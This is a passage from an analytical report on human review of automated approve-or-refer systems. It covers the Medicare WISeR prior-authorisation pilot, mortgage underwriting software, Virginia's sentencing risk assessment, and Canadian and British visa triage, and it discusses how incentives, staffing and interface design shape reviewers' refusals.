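Other accounts of the same report leave this unclear. RISE's *New report* mentions high initial refusal rates, long waits for conversations between doctors and reviewers, and elderly patients returning to clinics just to add to their records, all of which fit resubmission. But the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) quotes the figures from a lawsuit as 62% "initially approved" and 84% "after human review", which sounds more like clinicians overruling the AI. Perhaps the 22-point difference includes both kinds of approval.

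If clinicians corrected the software before Cohere sent out a decision, the patient waited a few days and never heard of the problem. But if the doctor had to resubmit the request, the patient received a refusal and may have had to make another visit.

Even with a 58% reversal rate, clinicians could have wrongly refused some of the remaining requests. PYMNTS reports that Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 92% of requests at least in part in 2024. Suppose 92 of every 100 requests in Texas were also valid, and the software approved only valid ones. Then 30 of the 38 referred requests were valid, and clinicians who approved 22 wrongly refused the other eight. The true number of wrongful refusals is probably lower, since CMS chose services that it considers prone to waste. Abe Sutton, who directs CMS's innovation centre, said he expected approval rates to differ at first from those in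 Medicare Advantage. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approval rates to rise as doctors learn what documents to send.

Testing whether clinicians were overruling the AI would require knowing, for each request, what the software recommended, what the clinician decided, and whether new records arrived in between. In June, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS for the number of approvals, refusals and dismissals in each state, along with appeal rates. Those numbers would be useful, but they can't show how far a clinician departed from the software. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that Cohere and Humata Health (the company for Oklahoma) both referred its request for refusal data to CMS.

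### Refusals and delays in CMS's records

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot. It published about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 others on 27 October. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes the second batch. EFF criticises the programme, but the figures come from the government's own files.

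Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. Cohere eventually approved 84% in Texas, and Innovaccer later reported approving about 80% in Ohio. Although CMS told all the companies to apply the same documentation requirements, Virtix's reviewers may have been stricter. Doctors in Washington may also have sent weaker requests or asked for different treatments, and the Ohio figure comes from a later period, when doctors had had time to learn the rules.

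CMS had its own doubts. In a letter of 17 March, it told Virtix that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete decision letters, and questioned whether its pattern of refusals followed the programme's guidance. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March:

| Company | State | Problem CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
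| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter | Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Incomplete letters and questionable patterns of refusal |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Its online portal was still not working after an extended deadline |

The companies are supposed to decide within three days, or two if waiting would endanger the patient. EFF found that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Genzeon accepted full responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said its clinical reviews had not suffered. CMS threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer. By September it had also required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the three-day limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement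 Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. Because CMS would not postpone the start, Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. This is a sensible way for an approve-only system to fail, since the government pays for some unnecessary treatment but patients get their care. It works only if the approvals reach the doctors. PYMNTS reports that, with the portal down for weeks, approvals in Ohio took longer than three days.

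Approval also does not guarantee immediate payment. In Arizona, doctors with approval from Zyter found that Medicare would not pay without a tracking number, which often arrived days later. Medicare's claims system issues that number without any involvement from the AI or a clinician.

The effects on patients are harder to measure. Ohio doctors who filled in a feedback form described patients crying in pain while they waited. Hospitals in Washington reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Their reports come from a survey of 16 hospitals in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report by the Office of Sen. Cantwell whose title is critical of the pilot. Hanson points out that CMS's letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. But a patient who spends two months in avoidable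 pain is harmed even if approval eventually comes.

A CMS spokesperson quoted by PYMNTS said that clinicians oversee all of the AI's decisions and that poor performance will lead to corrective action. The letters suggest that CMS does enforce the deadlines, but they provide much less evidence about whether refusals were correct, which is harder to check than whether a deadline was met.

### Who holds the authority, and whether WISeR will continue

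In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. One reason, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), was that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims.

That phrase can mislead, because GAO meant that authority had passed from Medicare's regular contractors to the technology companies, not from people to AI. The regular contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they have to follow the technology company's decision. In their case, the rules themselves give them formal control without effective control.

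The Department of Health and Human Services, CMS's parent department, replied that WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers and that the notice announcing it was only guidance. GAO answered that changing who decides, how they decide and how they are paid could alter the outcome even if the criteria stay the same. It acknowledged that clinicians must make the final refusals, and said the pilot's effect on coverage was still unclear.

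GAO's finding gave opponents a way to repeal the programme, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal resolution. A House committee had approved a spending bill in June that would have cut off WISeR's funding, but the bill stalled. As of early December 2026, the pilot is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December, and Hanson notes that opponents could use the next spending bill to try to stop it. CMS plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031. It has already postponed two of the services, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. A 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions.

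### Mortgage software that approves or refers

American mortgage lenders have used a similar design since the 1990s. A lender enters the applicant's income, debts, credit history and deposit into underwriting software, which estimates the risk of default. The system run by Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, returns "approve" for low-risk loans and "refer with caution" for others. The scoring system of the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures mortgages, returns "accept" or "refer", and neither system has a result that means "refuse".

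Approval is less final here than in insurance, because the lender still has to verify the applicant's documents and can turn the loan down. After an FHA referral, an underwriter has to assess the application by hand if the lender wants to go ahead. FHA policy is that no lender should refuse a borrower solely because of the software's risk assessment.

Yet a referral changes the rules that apply to the borrower. The FHA's standards for manual underwriting normally cap monthly debt payments at 43% of income, or 50% with strong compensating factors such as savings, but the software can approve loans above those limits. Suppose two applicants each have debt payments of 52% of income, and the software approves one but refers the other because of missed payments in the past. The underwriter has to refuse the second applicant, however good the explanation for the missed payments, so the software's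 referral has the effect of a refusal.

Many lenders don't offer manual underwriting, because it takes longer than processing an automatic approval and they may worry about the extra risk of default. At these lenders, a "refer" result from the software amounts to a refusal, although the applicant can try elsewhere.

Federal lending data don't show how many referred applicants get a manual review, or how many of those get a loan, because the data have no separate entry for whether a person underwrote the loan by hand. Lenders do report the software's result and the final decision on each application to federal regulators, who could use them to calculate the refusal rate among referred loans. The public version of the data leaves out the software's result. Even with the full data, a low approval rate for referred loans could mean either that underwriters reviewed the applications carefully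 and found bad risks, or that no one reviewed them.

### How pay turns a referral into a refusal

Earlier sections described clinicians who refuse too much because a referral biases them. WISeR and the mortgage rules show that how an organisation pays for, schedules and staffs the work can also lead to too many refusals, even when every reviewer judges well.

WISeR's companies earn money only when a request or claim fails. For each refusal that stands, CMS pays

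average Medicare spending on the treatment × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The discount reflects the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare already denied as unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier ranges from 90% to 100%, depending on measures such as speed and accuracy. If Medicare usually spends $4,000 on a treatment and the discount is 10%, a refusal earns the company $900 with the best quality score and $810 with the worst, while an approval earns it nothing. But Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, so their pay doesn't depend on whether they approve or refuse.

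CMS has tried to make wrong refusals unprofitable. A company gets no payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, or if an appeal succeeds. The company must also pay for reviewing resubmissions and can be removed from the pilot if it is often inaccurate, according to CMS answers posted by Warren County, New Jersey.

These safeguards depend on doctors resubmitting requests that were wrongly refused. Suppose the company wrongly refuses the $4,000 treatment, and a second review would cost it $50. The company keeps $900 if the doctor gives up and loses $50 if the doctor resubmits and succeeds. On those figures, a wrong refusal is profitable on average if more than about 5% of doctors give up, so the quality multiplier, at $90 per refusal, is a weak deterrent. The calculation leaves out the risk of expulsion, which could cost the company much more than $50, and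 it doesn't show that any company has refused requests for this reason.

The company can affect how many requests fail without telling clinicians to refuse more. It decides how many clinicians to employ, how strictly to check documents and how helpful its staff are on the telephone. Cutting costs in any of these areas tends to raise the company's income from refusals.

CMS also requires companies to exempt doctors from the process if they submit at least 10 requests and have at least 90% of them approved, and a company may set a lower threshold. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* announces a threshold of 80%, even though Virtix earns nothing from exempt doctors' requests. So the financial incentive doesn't explain everything the companies do.

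### How deadlines and staffing do the same

Suppose the software refers 3,000 requests, as at the middle threshold in the earlier example, and 69% of them are valid. The insurer's clinicians can read only 2,000 before the deadline. If the insurer refuses the other 1,000 for insufficient information, it wrongly refuses about 690 valid requests. Among the 2,000 they read, the clinicians would wrongly refuse about 112 valid requests if they used the best criterion from the earlier calculation. The staff shortage would cause about six times as many wrong refusals as the clinicians' own mistakes.

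The insurer could instead approve every request it has not reviewed in time, including about 310 that fail its rules. At the costs used earlier, $1,000 for a wrong approval and $5,000 for a wrong refusal, this would do about $310,000 of harm, compared with about $3.45 million from refusing all the unreviewed requests. Doctors would resubmit some of the refused requests, which would narrow the gap, but closing it would take a great many resubmissions.

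A third possibility is that the insurer misses the deadline and lets requests wait. The delays aren't counted as refusals, and no clinician has to sign anything. But a long enough wait leaves the patient no better off than a refusal would, and it doesn't give the doctor any reasons to answer, as a refusal does.

A strict deadline without enough staff can therefore leave patients worse off, because the insurer can meet it by refusing requests unread, while approving them may cost it money. A regulator that measures only speed would see an improvement. To notice the problem, it would also have to count refusals for missing information and check how many of those requests are approved when the doctor resubmits them.

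Administrative rules can stop a request as well. The Office of Sen. Cantwell (2026) complained in a letter that under Virtix's system only the employee who submitted a request could see it. If that person was ill or had left the clinic, the request could become inaccessible or lapse. An insurer could lose requests this way even if its reviewers were impartial.

The patient may also give up. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every few months for a spinal injection. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later for the injection. His clinic then asked him to come in a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, and he didn't go. If his next request is refused because that form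 is missing, the records will show an incomplete file, and the clinician will have applied the rules correctly.

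## Courts and visa offices: software that may only favour the applicant

Insurers publish little evidence on whether a referral changes a clinician's decision. Virginia's courts offer better evidence because the state's sentencing commission has recorded every felony sentence since 1995, including the years before and after judges began using a tool meant only to keep people out of prison.

### Virginia's risk assessment

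In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, legislators aimed to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from the sentences the state's guidelines recommended to probation or, sometimes, a short jail term.

The commission introduced a risk assessment for this purpose statewide in July 2002. The checklist, based on the records of 1,500 earlier offenders, predicts whether someone will commit another felony. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for factors such as age, employment and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison add nine. If the total is below a cut-off, the judge's worksheet has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". If it is above, the box stays empty and the guidelines apply as before.

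The tool covers only people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who have no violent record and for whom the guidelines already recommend jail or prison. It never recommends a longer sentence, and judges may ignore it.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) first compares defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those who scored just above it. The two groups were alike in age, record and recommended sentence, but only defendants below the cut-off had the tick. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The tick therefore affected sentencing, but this comparison can't show whether judges became more lenient with defendants who had it or harsher with those who didn't.

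The second comparison helps to settle that. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences from the two years before the tool arrived with those from the two years after, using defendants it did not cover to allow for other changes in the courts. Average punishment did not fall, as it should have if judges had become more lenient with low scorers and treated everyone else as before. In an *Online Appendix* to the later journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimate that the share of eligible defendants who were locked up rose by one percentage point. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.7, so any reduction was very small.

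Stevenson and Doleac estimated the score each defendant would have received, including those sentenced before 2002. After the tool arrived, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The researchers conclude that judges responded as much to the absence of a recommendation as to the recommendation.

Judges diverted 44% of the defendants with a tick and 16% of those without one. If 1,000 defendants were split equally between the two groups, judges would divert 220 from the first and 80 from the second. Suppose they would have diverted 180 and 120 without the tool. The total would be 300 either way, but 40 people would avoid prison because they had a tick, and 40 others would go to prison because they lacked one, with no recommendation against them to point to.

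*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on such tools, finds that their effect on bail and sentencing decisions is modest or nonexistent. In Virginia, the average effect was close to zero because two larger effects in opposite directions largely offset each other.

### What judges did with their discretion

The tool did not make the public noticeably safer. In the 2019 paper, the share of offenders convicted of another felony within three years rose by about one percentage point, though according to the appendix this rise is too small to distinguish from chance.

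One reason is that the tool was not very accurate. If you picked one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the first would have the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model, which reached only 59%. An empty box should therefore have only slightly raised a judge's estimate of how dangerous a defendant was.

Another reason is that judges had aims besides preventing crime. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. Young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated them as less to blame. In the journal version of the 2019 paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. In one of their simulations, judges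 gave no jail or prison time to any low scorer, and the incarceration rate fell by about 19 points.

So judges kept much of the control in practice, since their own views often determined the outcome. This did not always benefit defendants. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. Albright (2023) found a similar pattern in bail decisions, where recommending leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. If judges are more willing to accept favourable recommendations for some groups than for others, a tool that makes only favourable recommendations can still increase inequality.

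### The same effect in reverse

Virginia also has a risk assessment for sex offenders, which was designed to count only against them. A high score raises the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%, while a low score changes nothing. Yet after the commission introduced it in 2001, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about 24%.

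Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges could cite a low score to defend themselves politically if someone they released reoffended. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have. This is a hypothesis, and sex offenders made up just 3% of the cases, but the same incentive could affect an insurer's clinicians. If the software has not approved a request, a clinician who approves it takes sole responsibility, while one who refuses it can cite the software's result in support.

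### How far Virginia's results apply elsewhere

The Virginia study comes close to directly testing whether a one-directional tool also has effects in the other direction, because the tool could formally lead only to leniency and the researchers could see what happened to the people it passed over. But the tool only advised judges, who sentenced everyone, whether or not the box was ticked. Seeing both kinds of case may have made an empty box more noticeable to judges than a referral is to a clinician who sees only referrals.

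Judges could also find the score by turning a few pages, so some may have reacted to a high score rather than to the empty box. Nearly 90% of felony convictions came from guilty pleas, in which prosecutors have a lot of influence over the sentence, so prosecutors may be responsible for part of the change. About 30% of the defendants who appeared eligible were never assessed.

The evidence that high scorers fared worse is the weakest part of the argument. The commission had no scores for people sentenced before 2002, so Stevenson and Doleac had to estimate them from age, offence and criminal record. But average punishment did not fall, a finding that doesn't depend on those estimates and is hard to explain if the tool only helped people.

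### Canada's visitor visas

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses software that can favour visa applicants but not refuse them. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, the department began using it in 2018 for online applications from China and India, and extended it to all other countries in January 2022.

A visitor to Canada must be eligible, which includes being likely to leave at the end of the visit, and admissible, which someone with a serious criminal record may not be. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that the software approves the eligibility of routine applications. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. Routine applications include those from some people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident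 Visa Applications* (2022). The software sorts the remaining applications by complexity, and officers decide both eligibility and admissibility.

In Canada, an officer handles every application, so the software never fully clears a case on its own. It may favour the applicant on only one part of the decision, and the officer can still notice a mistake there when reviewing the other part.

IRCC (2022) states that the system "never refuses or recommends refusing applications". The same was true of Virginia's checklist for nonviolent offenders, so the system could still affect refusals. An officer who knows that the software approves routine applicants can infer that an unapproved one is unusual. Sorting applications by complexity may strengthen that impression, although a self-employed applicant with irregular income can have a complex application and fully intend to go home. Applicants have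 to satisfy the officer that they will leave, so a little extra doubt can lead to a refusal.

Canadian departments have to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for such systems, a questionnaire whose result determines the safeguards each system needs. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) lists the visa software at impact level 2, the second lowest of four. IRCC also assessed a related tool for work permits, and its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives the project's title as "Automated Triage and Positive Eligibility Determinations". The promise that only officers refuse people fits the positive determinations well, but triage also affects the applicants who don't get a positive determination.

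The gradual introduction of the visa software would allow a comparison like the one in Virginia. From 2018 until January 2022, it sorted applications from China and India but not from other countries. If officers became more likely to refuse non-routine applicants from those two countries than similar applicants from elsewhere, that would suggest the software had an effect. The comparison would be rougher than Virginia's, because the pandemic disrupted travel differently in different countries.

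### Britain's traffic lights

Britain's Home Office, which handles visas, went further and rated the risk of each application. Its "streaming tool", in use from 2015, asked a series of yes/no questions and rated the application green, amber or red. Officers made every decision, so the tool was not allowed to decide any application itself. It is still useful evidence about what can happen when software refers cases to officers, because its rating determined how much time and checking each case received.

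Bolt, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined two of the offices that used it (*An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, 2017). The table gives his figures for visit visas at Croydon in January and February 2017. The time per application is based on a 7.4-hour working day.

| Rating | Applications | Visa issued | Daily target per officer | Time per application |
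|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96% | 75 | 6 minutes |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81% | 35 | 13 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 49% | 25 | 18 minutes |

These rates don't show that the ratings influenced anyone. If the tool was good at predicting which applications were weak, officers who never saw a rating would also have refused more of the red ones. Officers issued visas to almost half of the red applicants, so they clearly weren't treating red as an order to refuse. Among applications to settle in Britain, they approved a larger share of red ones (72%) than amber ones (62.5%).

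Bolt was more concerned about how the office organised its work. He warned of confirmation bias, in which officers look for evidence that fits the rating and give too little weight to evidence against it. Managers concentrated their checks on decisions that departed from the rating, such as refusing a green application or approving a red one. Croydon had more than 3,600 such decisions in two months and only five managers to check them. Officers who agreed with the rating were much less likely to have to defend their decisions, which gave them a reason to follow it even if they had no opinion of the tool.

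When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend them by citing the rating. The rating could also change for reasons unrelated to the applicant. Staff at Croydon recalled that temporarily deleting one question had turned some green applications amber and created extra work.

The Home Office rejected Bolt's recommendation on confirmation bias. It said that streaming did not determine whether an officer issued a visa, because officers had to assess every application against the immigration rules. It also said that a new system of checks, introduced in April 2017 after the inspection, included a daily random sample that would cover approved green applications. The random sample addresses part of Bolt's criticism. The duty to assess every application is a weaker answer, because an officer can complete the assessment and still judge the evidence differently after seeing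 the word "red".

Three years later, *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) partly supported the department. After interviewing staff and watching them work, inspectors were confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically, but less sure that they considered each green application on its merits. Staff at Croydon told them that 99.5% of green applications succeeded, and the target was 54 a day. Managers still had to validate any proposed decision that did not match the rating.

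At that approval rate, a green rating was nearly the same as an approval, even though an officer signed the decision. This probably did little harm to applicants rated green. It was unfair to applicants with equally good cases who were rated red, because they had to convince first an officer and then a manager.

Who those people were depended partly on their nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, took the Home Office to court. Relocate Magazine's *UK abandons racist visa algorithm* reports that the department's lawyers admitted it kept a confidential list of "suspect" nationalities, and that applicants of those nationalities automatically received a red rating. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before any judgment, and replaced it with what EIN, an immigration law news service, calls an interim system for routing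 applications. Inspectors from ICIBI, which Bolt had led, found in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that the replacement appeared to comply with equality law.

### When a score counts as a decision

Organisations that use software to sort people usually say that the sorting is not a decision, an argument that European law has considered. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

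The leading case began when a lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score but would not reveal how it had weighed the factors. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them. SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not made a decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

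The ruling depended on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused applicants with a low score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. The same score might not count as one if lenders often overruled it.

An ordinary bare referral would probably not meet this standard. In the earlier example of 3,000 referred insurance requests, a clinician who weighs the referral correctly refuses 28%, and one who counts it twice refuses 45%. Neither is close to "almost all". The SCHUFA test therefore covers software that in effect makes the decision, but it can miss software that biases the person who decides.

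High refusal rates can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that clinicians rely on the software when they do not. If the software refers only very weak requests, a careful clinician who ignores the referral will still refuse nearly all of them. Showing reliance requires knowing what the clinician would have decided without the software.

The test is a better fit for some of the mortgage lenders described earlier. If a lender offers no manual underwriting, a "refer" result would probably count as a decision under EU law, even though the software cannot issue a refusal.

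Article 22 is also not limited to unfavourable decisions, so an insurer whose software approves a treatment without human involvement may need to rely on one of the exceptions. Few patients would complain about an approval, but the court described the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

### European and British rules on human involvement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. High-risk uses include assessing visa applications, creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits.

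The duties for these uses don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU postponed them through an amending law published on 24 July 2026, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes. The rules for some other high-risk systems start in 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

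Article 14 may affect bare referrals more than the SCHUFA ruling does. Because a bare referral is hard to interpret, a provider might have to explain how often referred cases turn out to be valid. But the article mostly concerns what reviewers are able to do, and reviewers who are aware of automation bias can still be swayed by it. In the flight simulator experiments, teaching people about omission errors did not significantly reduce them.

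The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed Britain's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. Whoever applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Organisations may fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they tell those people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

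Under the British test, a refusal that takes a doctor 1.2 seconds would be hard to describe as meaningfully human. A clinician who spends ten minutes on a referred file would almost certainly pass, even if the referral led them to refuse on less evidence. The test can therefore identify reviewers who barely look at a file, but it is poorly suited to detecting bias in those who read it carefully. Utah's requirement of independent medical judgement addresses that bias more directly, though it is harder to enforce.

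The British test also makes it harder to treat a favourable outcome as if no decision had been made, as DWP appears to do with the Universal Credit advances it approves automatically. No human is involved in those approvals, so they are automated decisions if they are significant enough for the law to cover. A refusal would not be an automated decision, provided the member of staff who declined the advance had really considered the claim.

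## How to keep the reviewer's judgement independent, and how to test it

A clinician in Utah must use independent medical judgement, but may still be influenced by knowing that the software did not approve the request. Independence depends less on this legal requirement than on what the insurer shows its clinicians, how much time it gives them and how it pays them.

### Hiding why a case arrived

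The insurer can remove the referral label, so the clinician sees only the patient's file. A clinician who doesn't know the software referred a request can't count the referral twice. In an approve-only system, though, clinicians know that every file in the queue is a referral. To hide the referrals, the insurer also has to mix in requests that the AI would have approved.

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example takes 1,000 requests at random from the 7,000 that the AI approves and adds them to the 3,000 that it refers to the clinicians. About 10 of the added requests fail the insurer's rules. The share of failing requests in the queue drops from 31% to 23.5%, and the clinicians can't tell which group a request came from.

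At $50 a review, this costs $50,000. It could also harm patients, because clinicians who refuse 2% of valid requests would refuse about 20 of the 990 valid ones added. The insurer can prevent this harm by sending out the AI's approvals first and giving the clinicians unmarked copies. The clinicians' answers then show the insurer how they judge ordinary requests without affecting any patient.

There is little direct evidence that hiding information in this way works. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (2025) cites a review of forensic mental health research, in which most studies examined bias but few described effective ways to reduce it.

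There is better evidence on how much accuracy is lost by hiding the AI's estimates from reviewers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI model GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. In one arrangement, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. Together they judged 74.9% of statements correctly when people saw the AI's estimates and 74.7% when they didn't, so hiding the estimates barely reduced accuracy.

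But those people received only the statements the AI was unsure about. When people decided every statement, hiding the AI's estimates lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 68.9%. If an insurer's AI can only approve requests, its reviewers also receive the ones it would confidently have refused, so hiding its scores would probably lower accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Hiding the fact that the AI deferred may also remove a useful prompt, since Bondi and colleagues' volunteers did slightly better when they knew it had.

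### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The insurer can delay the AI's output instead of hiding it altogether. The clinician records a provisional decision, then sees the output and may change the decision.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain judge three invented criminal cases from witness statements, either before or after seeing a supposed AI's rating of the defendant's guilt. The rating was correct in the first two cases and wrong in the third. In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the rating were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. Seeing the rating first helped when it was correct, as 63% of that group judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged before seeing it.

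The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong rating and could confirm or modify it. Of these, 43% ended with the right answer, compared with 34% in the other group, and chance could explain that gap. Recording a judgement first did little to protect people once they saw the AI's answer. An insurer could therefore keep the provisional decision on file and ask for a reason whenever a clinician changes an approval to a refusal.

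Professionals may hold on to their first answers more firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings, with an AI that flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. The eight who recorded their diagnoses before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers afterwards.

The chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the 60% mark among the radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, and by 11 points among those who diagnosed first. Those who diagnosed first rarely changed their answers, so most of their 11-point jump probably came from differences between the findings themselves. The 13-point gap between the groups is a better estimate of the flag's influence. Recording a diagnosis first reduced that influence but didn't make the radiologists more accurate. They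 scored 90%, compared with 91% for those who saw the flags immediately and 94% for the AI alone.

Psychologists call this kind of obstacle a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared such obstacles with simple explanations. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and choose a replacement. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people without AI named the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who got the suggestion with an explanation and 27% for those who faced an obstacle. The obstacles therefore prevented about half of the drop in accuracy. Across all meals, people with an obstacle did about as well as those with an explanation (57% and 56%), and both groups did better than people without AI (42%).

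The benefit was less certain for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. They followed the wrong suggestion 50% of the time with an explanation and 37% with an obstacle, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who do enjoy it followed the wrong suggestion 77% of the time with an explanation and 57% with an obstacle, though they also liked the obstacles less. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. A prompt that works for meals may therefore not work for an insurer's medical files.

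### Training and explanations

General warnings have had mixed results. Teaching people about automation errors only partly helped in Skitka's flight simulator, and telling them how accurate an AI was made no significant difference in Kokje and colleagues' experiments. Vicente and Matute had more success in three experiments with medical decisions, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, particularly when they stressed the risk of error instead of the AI's accuracy.

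The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper on human oversight recommends showing trainees examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which experiencing failures during training reduced automation bias. An insurer could train its clinicians on valid requests that the software wrongly referred. It would need new examples whenever it changed the software or the threshold.

Explanations help when they make the AI's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. "No record of physiotherapy" is a poor explanation because the clinician has to read all forty pages to check it. "Page 31 records two weeks of physiotherapy, and the plan requires six" is better because the clinician can check it in a few seconds.

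*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave some of the work to people, on shortest-path puzzles and spelling corrections. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. People can check the answers to both tasks themselves. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations in medicine don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

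### Planted cases

Airports test their screeners with Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times. The screener learns immediately whether they caught the threat. The EDPS paper recommends this method to keep people alert when real errors are rare.

An insurer could plant files for which a panel of clinicians had already agreed on the right answer. Airports plant threats because missing one is a screener's worst mistake, but an insurer that planted only invalid requests would reward clinicians for refusing. It should also plant valid requests that look weak, because the software tends to refer those wrongly.

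Planted cases can expose inattention that ordinary records hide, as the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test did. It is less clear that they make reviewers better at the job, because the bursts of common targets that Wolfe and colleagues tried also increased false alarms.

At ten minutes a file, 50 planted files a year would take each clinician about eight hours. If a clinician wrongly refused 10 of 50 valid files, their true rate of wrong refusals could be from about 11% to 33%. The results are therefore more useful for comparing ways of presenting files across a whole team than for judging one clinician.

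### A second reader

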